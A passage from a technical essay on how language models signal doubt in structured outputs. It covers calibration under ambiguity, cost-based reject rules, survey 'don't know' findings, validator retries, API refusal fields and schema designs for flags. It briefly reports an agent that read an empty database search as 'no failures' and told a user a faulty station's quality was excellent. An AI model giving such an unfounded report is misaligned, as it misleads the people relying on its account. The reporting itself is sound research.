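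Drawing ten samples barely improved on the ECE of 0.276 that comes from treating every answer as 100% certain, probably because the models returned the same label nearly every time. Cook and Song used only one randomness setting, which was fairly low. *Position*, a critique of uncertainty measures for language models, argues more generally that most of them measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct, so a model that always makes the same mistake looks certain.

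Stated percentages can do much better than they do in this table. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model, although on only 99 trivia questions. Other results are less encouraging. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that models from several families, asked for a best guess and a confidence score in JSON, consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Their scores were almost always near zero when they said they didn't know, so the number added little to the words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that two reasoning models were systematically overconfident when they stated a figure, while a probe of their activations was nearly calibrated. A developer would have to test the percentage on their own model and task before relying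 on it. (What to do once it drops below some threshold is a separate decision.)

### What 55% could mean

Suppose a model labels the login ticket "billing" with 55% confidence. That score may reflect a prediction of how annotators would split, a lack of knowledge that would settle the matter, or uncertainty about whether the label should name the customer's complaint or the team that has to act first. Each case calls for a different response, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies.

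Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that a model's probabilities alone cannot separate real spread among valid answers from the model's own ignorance. They divide a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = entropy(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The true distribution of answers is p* and the model's is p. The entropy measures how spread out the valid answers are, and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from p*. Suppose the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If annotators also split 55–45, the entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0. If the only right label is "technical", which the model gave 0.45, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the output can distinguish them.

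The difficulty disappears when every question has one right answer, because the entropy of the true distribution is then zero and any spread in the model's answers must be its own error. That is why the usual measures do well on ordinary trivia. Tomov and colleagues found that these measures fell close to chance on questions with several valid answers. Their estimate of the true distribution is debatable, though. They counted how often facts occur together in text, which makes Elsa a 67% answer and Anna a 33% answer when a model is asked to name one princess in *Frozen*. Both names are correct, and it isn't obvious that a model should prefer Elsa because people write about her more.

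Ambiguity also breaks the scoring. Benchmarks usually allow one right label per item, often the one that most annotators chose. Suppose a company has 100 tickets exactly like the login ticket and a model labels all of them "billing". Its Brier score then depends on what the company counts as right:

| Model's confidence in "billing" | Scored against the majority label | Scored against one random annotator per ticket |
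| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.2475 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.45 |

If the model is scored against the majority label, it does best by claiming 100% confidence, because "billing" counts as right every time. Confidence that matches human opinion then looks seriously underconfident. If the company accepted either label, 100% would also be best, but because neither answer could be wrong. Somebody has to decide what a model's confidence is supposed to predict before asking whether it is calibrated on ambiguous questions. Cook and Song argue that doubt in classification comes mostly from ambiguity in the task, but they also scored each text against a single label.

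Unclear wording also makes measures of a model's uncertainty less reliable. *Why Don't You Know?* isolated this effect by writing 539 questions in three versions. One version had a single answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one left out so much context that no reading was better than the others. The researchers tested sixteen uncertainty measures on five models and scored how well each measure ranked the answers, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for an ideal one. Every measure did worse when unclear questions were added to the single-answer ones. The score for stated confidence dropped from 0.61 to 0.42, and the score for the probability of the whole answer dropped from 0.58 to 0.44. Unclear wording tended to *lower* the measured uncertainty, so a vague ticket could get a more confident label than a detailed one.

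Wagner's results are similar for questions that have no answer. On a scale where 0 is roughly average, a small Gemma model's confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions, so the last group looked like ordinary mistakes. On the Reddit questions, confidence was almost useless for spotting a false premise, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.58. These were small models, but the results did not improve with size within the range Wagner tested.

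### Do the probabilities follow human disagreement?

A model's 55% would still be useful if it matched the annotators' 55%, whatever the reason. The standard test is ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie and colleagues released in 2020. Annotators read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nie and colleagues took items on which earlier annotators had disagreed and collected 100 new labels for each, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). A later project, VariErr, rechecked 500 of the items to separate annotators' errors from genuine disagreement.

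*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open reasoning models with these human labels on three sets of items. After reasoning, the models' probabilities were closer to the spread of human labels in 19 of 21 comparisons, though usually not by much. On one set, Qwen's distance from that spread fell from 0.093 to 0.080 (0 is a perfect match), even though its accuracy fell from 69% to 64%.

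They then gave each model reasoning written by another model. On the same set of items, the reasoning accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, so it almost entirely determined which label came first. But 83% of the variation in distance from the human spread depended on which model read the reasoning. If a ticket system uses a model's probabilities after the model has reasoned, they may therefore reflect that model's habits more than how people's answers would divide.

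A model can match the amount of disagreement among annotators and still get the majority answer wrong. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts 80% "yes" when only 20% of annotators say "yes", which reverses the majority but has exactly the right variance. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), summarizing more recent work, says that models' label distributions partly match people's, with differences between models.

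Comparing several models may work better than asking one model for a confidence score. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), thirteen models labelled texts that human coders had already labelled. The models disagreed far more on the texts that had divided the humans. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. But clear but difficult texts could also divide both groups, so disagreement among models is better evidence that a ticket needs a second look than that it is ambiguous.

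### Do training and formats change calibration?

Some evidence suggests that further training a base model to follow instructions and please users harms its calibration. Cook and Song cite a 2022 report by Kadavath and colleagues that instruction tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite 2024 work with a similar finding about training on human feedback. Both findings are old, and developers can train for calibration directly.

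Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often the Tülu 3 family of open models abstained after each stage of training, but they didn't measure calibration. The early stages made the models abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. But when the context lacked a needed detail, training on example answers made them abstain much less, perhaps because few of the examples had missing details. The final stage, which rewarded correct answers that could be checked, then reduced abstention. No published study seems to have tracked calibration on ambiguous questions through the training of a current model.

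Constrained decoding changes the confidence figure, as it did on the login ticket, and the figure also depends on how the software applies the constraint. Reddy and colleagues found that a small Llama model's average confidence on maths problems was 0.393 under ordinary constrained decoding and 0.527 when it wrote a free draft first. That doesn't show which figure was closer to the model's accuracy. Cook and Song masked invalid tokens whenever they scored labels by token probability, so they had no unmasked version to compare. Nobody seems to have tested the same prompt and format with and without the mask to see whether calibration changes. A developer who can read the probabilities from before the mask should keep them, since they still include the probability of "both".

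Adding a confidence field to JSON doesn't seem to make the label less accurate. In Cook and Song's tests, accuracy was 72% with or without the field, and the stated confidence was slightly more informative when it came after the label. But they requested this JSON without enforcing it. Neither they nor ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for the confidence percentage in prose, so we can't tell from these studies whether JSON itself makes that percentage better or worse. There appears to be no direct study of stated confidence under an enforced schema, which is how many commercial systems would collect it.

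### Admitting ignorance and noticing ambiguity

A model that readily admits when it doesn't know a fact may not notice an ambiguity. The question about the kiosk in Madrid has a right answer that the model doesn't know, so a test only has to check whether the model admits it is guessing. But a model could know everything about billing and logins and still have to choose between two defensible labels for the login ticket.

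Rarely guessing at facts is a good reason to trust a model not to invent a date or a name, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would mention the second reading of a ticket. This is because in Wagner's smaller models, confidence helped to predict wrong answers but barely reflected whether a question was unanswerable.

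## When is a guess better than a flag or a broken format?

A guess is worth making when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong answer would do, is less than the harm of the least harmful alternative. If "billing" has a 55% chance of being the right label for a ticket, whether a model should return it also depends on how much harm a wrong label would do, and how much would come from flagging the ticket or breaking the format instead.

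### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) did this calculation for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The best rule is to reject an input when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

Write p for the chance that the best guess is right, E for the cost of a silent error and R for the cost of the cheapest alternative to guessing. A right guess costs nothing, so guessing costs (1 − p) × E on average. The system should guess when

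(1 − p) × E < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/E.

The threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a review. A manager who can't put a figure on the harm from a misrouted ticket, but thinks it about ten times as bad as a needless review, can use a threshold of 0.90. The model's estimate of p doesn't have to be exact either. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of R/E = 0.2, where any p above 0.8, such as 0.88 or 0.96, leads to the same decision.

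### Pricing the login ticket

Suppose a silent error costs the company $20, because the wrong team spends time on the ticket while the customer waits. An in-format flag costs $2, the price of having a person read the ticket and choose a queue. A format break costs $6, since somebody first has to find the ticket in an error log. (All three amounts are invented.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Guess | Flag | Format break | Best choice with an escape value | Best choice without one |
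| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | $1 | $2 | $6 | Guess | Guess |
| 0.80 | $4 | $2 | $6 | Flag | Guess |
| 0.70 | $6 | $2 | $6 | Flag | Guess or break |
| 0.55 | $9 | $2 | $6 | Flag | Break |

Flagging is best when p is below 0.90. If the developer hasn't provided an escape value, the model can't flag, so it should guess down to p = 0.70 and break the format only below that. At p = 0.80, the missing escape value raises the expected cost from $2 to $4, even though the model makes the best choice available. At p = 0.55, guessing has an expected cost of $9, compared with $6 for breaking the format.

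These figures depend on what counts as a correct guess. If either team could resolve the login ticket, p is close to 1 no matter how the annotators split, and a flag wastes $2. The 0.55 figure applies only if one of the teams would have to send the ticket back.

The costs in the table are also based on reviewers getting every flagged ticket right, which is doubtful when trained annotators disagree about the ticket. A reviewer who sees only the customer's message may do no better than the model. The ticket then goes to the wrong team 45% of the time, and the flag costs $2 + $9 = $11, more than the guess. At these prices, a review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 10 percentage points. A reviewer who can open the account record or call the customer could probably achieve that reduction, but rereading the message probably won't help much.

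A model's confidence can also be wrong. If its confidence is 0.92 on tickets it labels correctly 75% of the time, it will guess at an average cost of $5 when a flag would cost $2. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls these impossible to obtain in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. A company that found its model overconfident about "billing" could require 0.95 confidence for that label and 0.90 for "technical".

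### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every wrong label has cost the same. In the account-closing program, wrongly deleting an account costs much more than wrongly keeping it open. Suppose a wrongful deletion costs $500, and wrongly keeping an account open costs $5 because the customer has to ask again. If q is the chance that the customer who was "finished with this account until March" wants it closed, answering "close" costs $500 × (1 − q) on average and answering "keep" costs $5 × q.

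At q = 0.6, the expected cost is $200 for "close" and $3 for "keep", and the model should switch to "close" only when q passes 0.99. Breaking the format is never worthwhile here, because it costs $6 and "keep" costs at most $5. A $2 flag would be cheaper than "keep" once q exceeds 0.4, but would never save more than $3, so a safe label provides most of the benefit of an escape value.

Neither label is safe for the two mislabelled blood samples. Even if the hospital considered a wrong match only a thousand times as bad as a delay, the model would need p above 0.999 before answering. But delay also does harm, and does more if the patient is bleeding. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the penalty for declining to predict vary with the input.

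Errors cost more when an action can't be undone. For instance, the $20 cost of a misrouted ticket might be an average over nine tickets that agents notice and transfer for $5 each and a tenth that loses the company a customer worth $155. If agents could never transfer a ticket, every error would cost $155, and the threshold for flagging would rise from 0.90 to about 0.99.

### When reviewers can't keep up

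A flag costs $2 only if someone has time to review it. The table compares four rules on a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tickets, where p is 0.98 for 600 tickets, 0.85 for 250 and 0.55 for 150. The prices are the same as before, and we again assume that reviewers are always right.

| Rule | What the developer must know | Tickets flagged | Expected silent errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
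| Never flag | Nothing | 0 | 117 | $2,340 |
| Flag whenever p is below 0.90 | The costs | 400 | 12 | $1,040 |
| Flag the 150 least certain | The reviewers' capacity | 150 | 49.5 | $1,290 |
| Flag as few as possible, but keep errors to 5% of unflagged tickets | A tolerable error rate | 220 | 39 | $1,220 |

Chow's rule gives the lowest total loss, but it requires 400 reviews. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies the third rule, which suits cases where nobody can say precisely how bad an abstention is but people can handle only a limited number. *MOBA* (2019) combines a limit on abstentions with different weights for the two kinds of error. The fourth rule suits a developer who can't say how bad a flag is but knows how many mistakes are acceptable. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this rule to a 2005 proposal by Pietraszek.

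Under a cap, the savings depend heavily on which tickets the reviewers see. Flagging a ticket at p = 0.55 saves $7, while flagging one at 0.85 saves $1. If the 150 flags fell at random among the 400 doubtful tickets, they would save about $490 instead of $1,050. A model that receives one ticket per request can't apply the cap, because it has no information about how many other tickets need review. It can return a score for each ticket and let the program rank the tickets, provided the scores put the most likely errors first.

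The other cost is flagging clear tickets. If a flag costs $2 and an error costs $20, flagging a group of tickets saves money when the model would have got more than one in ten of them wrong. By that standard, GPT-5.5 did well on the livestream questions in EviBench, even though more than a third of its abstentions were unnecessary. But this calculation depends on reviewers checking every ticket equally carefully. If 19 out of 20 flagged tickets turn out to be fine, reviewers may start approving them without reading them, and each flag then costs $2 without preventing any errors.

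### What people do with "don't know"

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer respondents an escape value such as "no opinion". In a poll that George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with two real but very obscure pieces of legislation. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that in both projects the share fell to around one in ten when interviewers first offered an explicit "no opinion" option. As Smith points out in *Educated Don't Knows*, the correct share of non-answers to such questions is 100%, so the option reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

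Sturgis and Smith ran their own version in Britain in 2006, with two invented bills and a card that offered "neither support nor oppose" but no "don't know". Only 15% of respondents took a side on one bill and 11% on the other. Another fifth to a quarter chose the middle option, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them were expressing uncertainty without admitting ignorance. Nobody reading the data could distinguish these uncertain respondents from people with a balanced view. A ticket schema that offers "mixed" but not "unknown" would create the same confusion.

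The people who took a side seem to have guessed what the bill was about and answered accordingly, rather than choosing at random. Labour supporters were more likely to favour an "Agricultural Trade Bill", perhaps because they thought it was about aid and debt in poor countries.

The case against offering a "don't know" option comes mainly from a 2002 study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, which used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. They found that the option encouraged people to skip the work of forming an opinion, so researchers lost answers without improving the quality of the rest. Many survey organisations followed their advice and left it out. The wording matters too. *'No Opinion'-Filters* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1989) reports experiments in which strongly worded filter questions led people to expect difficult questions that they might not know enough to answer.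 This discouraged them from giving general opinions that they may well have held.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the advice again with 4,810 Americans online. Everyone got the same eight policy questions and could skip any of them, but only half saw a "don't know" option. Those without it skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. Those with it declined to answer 15% of the time, from about 6% on the easiest topics to 38.5% on the estate tax. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among the least informed respondents and by about 10 among the best informed.

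The evidence is mixed on whether those people had been hiding a lack of opinion or the option gave them an excuse not to think. As Krosnick's account predicts, the option moved the balance of opinion among people who took a side by only about 1 percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. But among the least informed respondents who took a side, about half wanted to keep the estate tax without the option and only 39% did with it. People who answered despite having the option also felt surer of their answers, especially about the estate tax.

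Forced answers therefore did little harm to most of the overall totals, but more to conclusions about particular groups. Similarly, with tickets, a manager counting complaints can tolerate more guesses than an agent who has to act on one. The comparison is limited, though, because one model tends to guess the same way each time. Its errors can add up, as they did on the manager's chart, while the errors of thousands of people guessing in different directions partly cancel out.

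The ten skipped questions may be the most useful result for developers. Everyone was allowed to skip, but almost nobody did until "don't know" was one of the answers. Most of the models in PhantomFill behaved similarly when they could reply in prose but had no escape value, although many ignored an escape value when they had one.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A developer who knows how much harm wrong answers and abstentions do could put that in the prompt, but models have responded poorly to this so far. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. Under those rules, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The ticket's threshold of 0.90 corresponds to λ = 9.

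The models kept answering almost everything, even when λ was 100 and they needed 99% confidence to justify answering. Telling them to base the decision on their confidence changed very little. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also reports abstention rates near zero for eleven models, with penalties of up to 100.

Wang and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer and instead applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved all ten models' scores at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no model scored above zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

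Small open models can have the opposite problem. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave twelve of them trivia questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. They abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line saying to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare two numbers, they barely responded to the threshold.

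The models evidently reacted to being offered the option to abstain, much as Hippler and Schwarz's respondents did, but hardly at all to the instructions about when to use it. Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answered.

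For now, a developer who knows the costs should probably have the program compare the model's score with the threshold. But when Moon adjusted the models' confidence scores using one trivia dataset and applied the adjustment to another, a 75% threshold did worse than simply adding the "I abstain" line, so a company would need to set its threshold using its own tickets.

### Choosing without the costs

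An assistant seldom knows how much harm a wrong guess, a flag or a broken format would do, or who will read its answer, but the prompt often contains clues, though none is certain. The customer-support prompt in RAILS includes an instruction to assign a topic when in doubt, so that developer has already decided that a guess is less harmful. An escape value suggests that somebody has planned for flags, particularly if the schema explains when to use it. Labels such as "approve" or "delete" suggest that software may act on the answer, while "billing" suggests a queue from which an agent can transfer the ticket. In a chat, the user can ask a follow-up question, which makes both a wrong answer and a broken format less harmful.

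When the prompt gives no such clues, the assistant needs a default that works across a plausible range of stakes. If a silent error is 5 to 20 times as bad as a flag, the confidence threshold for guessing lies between 0.80 and 0.95. A model that has an escape value should use it when its best guess has more than about a one in ten chance of being wrong. A second reading that only one customer in fifty would mean isn't enough reason to flag.

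When the format has no room for a flag, the best default for an ambiguous question is to guess, preferring the label that is easier to correct if wrong. In the first table, a break was $3 cheaper than a guess at p = 0.55, but the $6 cost of a break assumed that somebody would find the failed ticket. If nobody does, the customer never gets a reply, which costs the company at least as much as a misrouted ticket. Even at $20 for a lost ticket, a 21% chance of losing it cancels the $3 advantage. If a model has no information about whether anyone reads the error log, it should return "billing".

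Guessing costs more when the input contains nothing to base a guess on. An invented quote from an untranscribed call is almost certainly wrong, so p is close to 0 and the guess costs nearly the full $20. Breaking the format would be cheaper unless the ticket was almost certain to get lost or the program badly needed the other fields in the same form. A disclaimer in a free-text field, like GPT-5.5's, avoids the choice between guessing and breaking the format.

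## What should happen when other software parses the answer?

The developer should include a value for uncertainty in the output format and make sure every later step handles it sensibly. Otherwise, when the model returns only a label, its uncertainty is usually lost, and the programs that read the label can't recover it.

### One ticket, four steps

Suppose the company in the login example automates more of its support. A classifier labels each message. A routing rule, which is one line of ordinary code, sends "billing" tickets to a refund agent and everything else to the technical queue. The refund agent is a second model that can look up accounts and issue refunds. Each month, a program counts the labels for a report.

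Suppose a classifier receives the message "I was charged for a plan I can't log in to". It gives "billing" a probability of 0.55 and "technical" 0.45, and returns "billing". The routing rule checks only whether the label is "billing", so the 45% chance of "technical" doesn't affect where the message is sent.

The developer's prompt for the refund agent begins, "This customer has a billing complaint," so the agent has no reason to ask what kind of complaint it is. It looks up the account and finds that the customer has never used the plan. Someone who knew about the failed login would recognise this as a symptom of the fault, but an agent told that the complaint is about billing treats it as a good reason for a refund. It returns the money and cancels a plan that the customer may have wanted to use. The report then lists one resolved billing complaint, and the engineers never hear about the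 failed login.

Describing the label accurately is part of the remedy. The prompt could read, "A classifier chose 'billing' over 'technical' for the message below," and include the message. The agent could then notice the words "can't log in" and check before cancelling anything.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a chain of this kind at a simulated factory. A user asked an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was "S4", so the search returned no rows. The agent took the empty result to mean no failures and wrote that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the most quality reports on the line that week. In a later test with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

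Chethan reduced that figure to zero by restricting the agent to a list of identifiers from the factory's own records. But the list only stops the agent from naming stations that don't exist. If a factory had two bonding stations and the user didn't say which one, the agent would have to pick one, and the search would return real rows, possibly for the wrong station.

### Retries can turn honest refusals into guesses

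Breaking the format to explain a problem doesn't reliably prevent this. The program can't route a paragraph, but a validator that retries will rerun the model until it produces an answer that parses.

Suppose a model breaks the format to say a ticket is unclear on 80% of its tries, and guesses a label on the rest. If the program allows five independent tries, the chance that all of them fail validation is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the program gets a guess 67% of the time. With ten tries, it gets one 89% of the time. Because the validator accepts only guesses, the model appears to guess on most unclear tickets, even though it is honest on four tries out of five.

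In practice, retries may not be independent. In Usman's tests with required fields, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the format in 74% of trials. If it would break the format on the same posts every time, retrying would change nothing. If its behaviour varies between tries, most posts would eventually get an answer. The 74% figure doesn't show which is true. A retry message such as "Your last answer was not valid JSON" could also push the model towards a guess sooner.

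The failed tries are useful evidence that a ticket is unclear, though. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tickets are unclear and the model breaks the format on 80 of them at the first try, while accidental errors spoil 1% of the 900 clear tickets. A program that sends every first failure to a person creates 89 reviews, 80 of which concern unclear tickets. A program that tries up to five times turns 47 of those 80 refusals into guesses. The developer can do better still by retrying when the output has an accidental error, such as a missing bracket, and sending the ticket to a person when the model explains why neither label fits.

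### What the commercial interfaces provide

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a separate signal for refusals, but it covers safety and policy, not doubt.

OpenAI adds a `refusal` field to the response when a model declines a request for safety reasons, because the refusal might not match the developer's schema. The program can check for that field first. Anthropic's API sets `stop_reason` to "refusal" when a safety classifier stops a request. A refusal may have no category or one of the five listed in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. None of the five covers an ambiguous question or missing evidence.

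If Claude itself declines in prose, the program gets no special signal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* classifies the model's own refusals as standard text responses. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists `end_turn` as the value for a response the model completed naturally, so "Neither label fits this ticket" would presumably end with the same value as "billing". Even safety refusals are easy to miss, because they arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and count as "succeeded" in a batch job. A monitor that only counts errors won't detect them.

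OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, which can lead to hallucinations if the input is completely unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a specific sentence in such cases. This could work for a blank invoice, but the login ticket is closely related to its schema, and a required enum of "billing" and "technical" allows neither an empty value nor a sentence.

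In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a request on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer extracting data from images asks for a way to make the model refuse when an image contains nothing to extract. The `refusal` field would be a convenient way to signal this, but OpenAI still describes it as a signal for safety refusals.

In another forum thread, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer had told GPT-5.2 to leave all invoice fields at their default values if it couldn't extract anything meaningful. Given empty input, it returned a filled-in invoice with nonsensical values. (The developer saw this in OpenAI's online testing tool but could not reproduce it through the API.) Someone replied that one value, the year 1970, looked like the default the prompt had asked for. Many computer systems count time from the start of 1970, so it is a common default,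 but it is also a possible date. A default can only signal missing data if it could never be a real answer, so zero has the same problem as a default for an amount owed.

### Seven ways to make room for doubt

The table shows what a model could return for the login ticket under seven designs.

| Design | Output | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nullable field | `{"label": null}` | Every program that reads the field must handle null | Null doesn't show why there is no label |
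| "Unclear" label | `{"label": "unclear"}` | One more route for tickets | Old code may send it to the wrong team |
| Status and reason code | `{"status": "review", "reason": "two_labels_fit", "label": null}` | Someone has to define and maintain the codes | The fields can contradict each other |
| Result or error object | `{"outcome": {"error": "two_labels_fit"}}` | A longer schema and two kinds of answer to parse | The model may commit to a result too early |
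| List of labels | `{"labels": ["billing", "technical"]}` | A rule for tickets with two labels | The model may list every label to be safe |
| Confidence field | `{"label": "billing", "confidence": 0.55}` | A threshold tested on the company's own tickets | One number covers every kind of doubt |
| Explanation before the label | `{"explanation": "Charge and failed login", "label": "billing"}` | Longer, slower answers | The routing rule ignores the explanation |

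A nullable field is easy to add. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, but lets them allow null as one of a field's types. One of its examples does this for a temperature unit while listing only "F" and "C" as permitted values. Under the ordinary rules of JSON Schema, a value has to satisfy both conditions, so it is safer to add null to the list as well:

`{"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["billing", "technical", null]}`

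Anthropic allows at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null, across all the strict schemas in a request, so not every field in a long form can be nullable. Later searches can also miss null values. In SQL, the standard database language, a search for tickets whose label is not "billing" leaves out tickets whose label is null, so a manager who adds up the billing and non-billing tickets would miss all the doubtful ones.

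An "unclear" label avoids this, since databases store it like any other word, but the routing rule has to handle it. In the example, the rule sends everything except "billing" to the technical queue, so adding "unclear" to the schema without changing the rule would send every unclear ticket there too.

Reason codes let the program handle each kind of doubt differently. If the code is "two labels fit", the program can send the case to a person or apply a rule about which team acts first. If it is "not enough information", the program can look up the account record or ask the customer a question. But with separate fields, the model could return conflicting values, such as the status "ok" and the label "billing" with the reason "not enough information", and the program would need a rule for that too.

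Giving the model a choice between a result object and an error object rules out such contradictions. Someone in the invoice thread proposed this design, with an "insufficient_info" object as the alternative to the invoice. OpenAI doesn't allow the choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer has to put it inside a field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "outcome": {
      "anyOf": [
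        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["billing", "technical"]}
          },
          "required": ["label"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "error": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["two_labels_fit", "not_enough_information"]
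            }
          },
          "required": ["error"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["outcome"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Under constrained decoding, the model commits to answering or declining when it writes the word "label" or "error". If it writes "label" by default, it can then choose only "billing" or "technical". An ordinary enum that includes "unclear" would let it decline even after writing "label".

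A list of labels suits the login ticket best if both labels fit. Like the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues collected, it can record "both". But the list doesn't show whether the message is about both topics or could mean either one, and an empty list could mean that no label fits or that the evidence is missing. The report also needs a note that the label totals will add up to more than the number of tickets.

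Anthropic's example of a classification schema includes a confidence number. Its interface can't enforce a minimum or maximum, so the program reading the answer should check that it hasn't received 55 instead of 0.55. OpenAI's interface can enforce both limits, except for fine-tuned models.

An explanation helps the model choose a label only if it comes before the label. When OpenAI launched the feature in 2024, it suggested putting a field for reasoning steps before the answer. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, but Claude writes all required fields before any optional ones. An optional explanation at the top of the schema would therefore come after a required label, too late to affect it.

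Naming the field "reasoning" can lead to a refusal on newer Claude models, because Anthropic treats it as a possible attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead. Claude can also reason before it starts the JSON if the developer turns on its thinking mode, since the schema doesn't apply to that part of the output.

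No study seems to compare all these designs on the same tickets. A reasonable choice for the ticket system would be a short explanation, then a list of labels, then a reason code. The program would route tickets with one label as before and send the rest to a person along with the explanation. The developer should still test it on unclear tickets first, because many of the models in PhantomFill ignored the escape values they had.

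### Who receives the doubt

None of these designs helps if the next step rejects the signal or has nowhere to send it. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, includes a prompt that tells a model checking tool calls to flag any argument that is missing or contains a placeholder such as "N/A" or "unknown". That makes sense for a refund tool, which needs a real account number. But if a developer put the same checker after the ticket classifier, it would flag every honest "unknown", and a retry would then prompt the classifier for a more definite answer.

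Whether it helps for a model to decline a question depends on what the product does next. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical policy. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and answered 24.8% incorrectly. Ten models with higher accuracy gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Haiku's tendency to decline would benefit a product that sends declined questions to a person, but a product without that fallback would leave a fifth of the questions unanswered.

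### When a tool call lacks an argument

A tool call is another kind of form, in which the model has to supply the arguments the developer requires. If a user asks "What's the weather?", the model can ask for a location or guess one. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives this example and warns that Claude might fill in "New York, NY". It says that Claude Opus is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to notice a missing argument and ask for it. A weather report for the wrong city does little harm, but an agent that guesses a missing account number could refund the wrong customer.

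Some developers give the model instructions that can conflict with the required format. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a study of agents with unreliable tools, includes a prompt that tells the model never to invent missing arguments, while the settings force it to call a particular function with required fields. If the conversation doesn't include a value for one of those fields, the model has to break either the instruction or the schema. A developer who wants the model to ask for missing information has to let it answer without calling the function.

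Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, tested whether models ask for information when they need to. They took requests that a given tool could handle and removed the information for one required argument. Other requests were complete or needed a tool that the model didn't have. The model could call the tool, ask a follow-up question, say that it was unable to answer, or answer directly, which was always wrong because every question needed a tool. Of the models tested, all of them now old, GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61% of the time, and eight open models did so 43% to 51% of the time. When an argument was missing, the Qwen and xLAM models asked for it more than half the time but still often made it up.

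In some conversations in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, one request lacks a value or a tool that the model needs. The model is supposed to ask or explain the problem, but the leaderboard's scorer doesn't check what it does at that point. Liu and Han (2026) checked this in *Asking Earns Nothing*. They found 223 pairs of requests that were identical except that one lacked something the model needed. In each pair, the complete request called for an action that changed something, such as buying shares or sending a message.

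The table shows how often each model attempted such an action when it should have, and how often it held back when it should have. A model that always acted or always held back would average 50% across the two rates.

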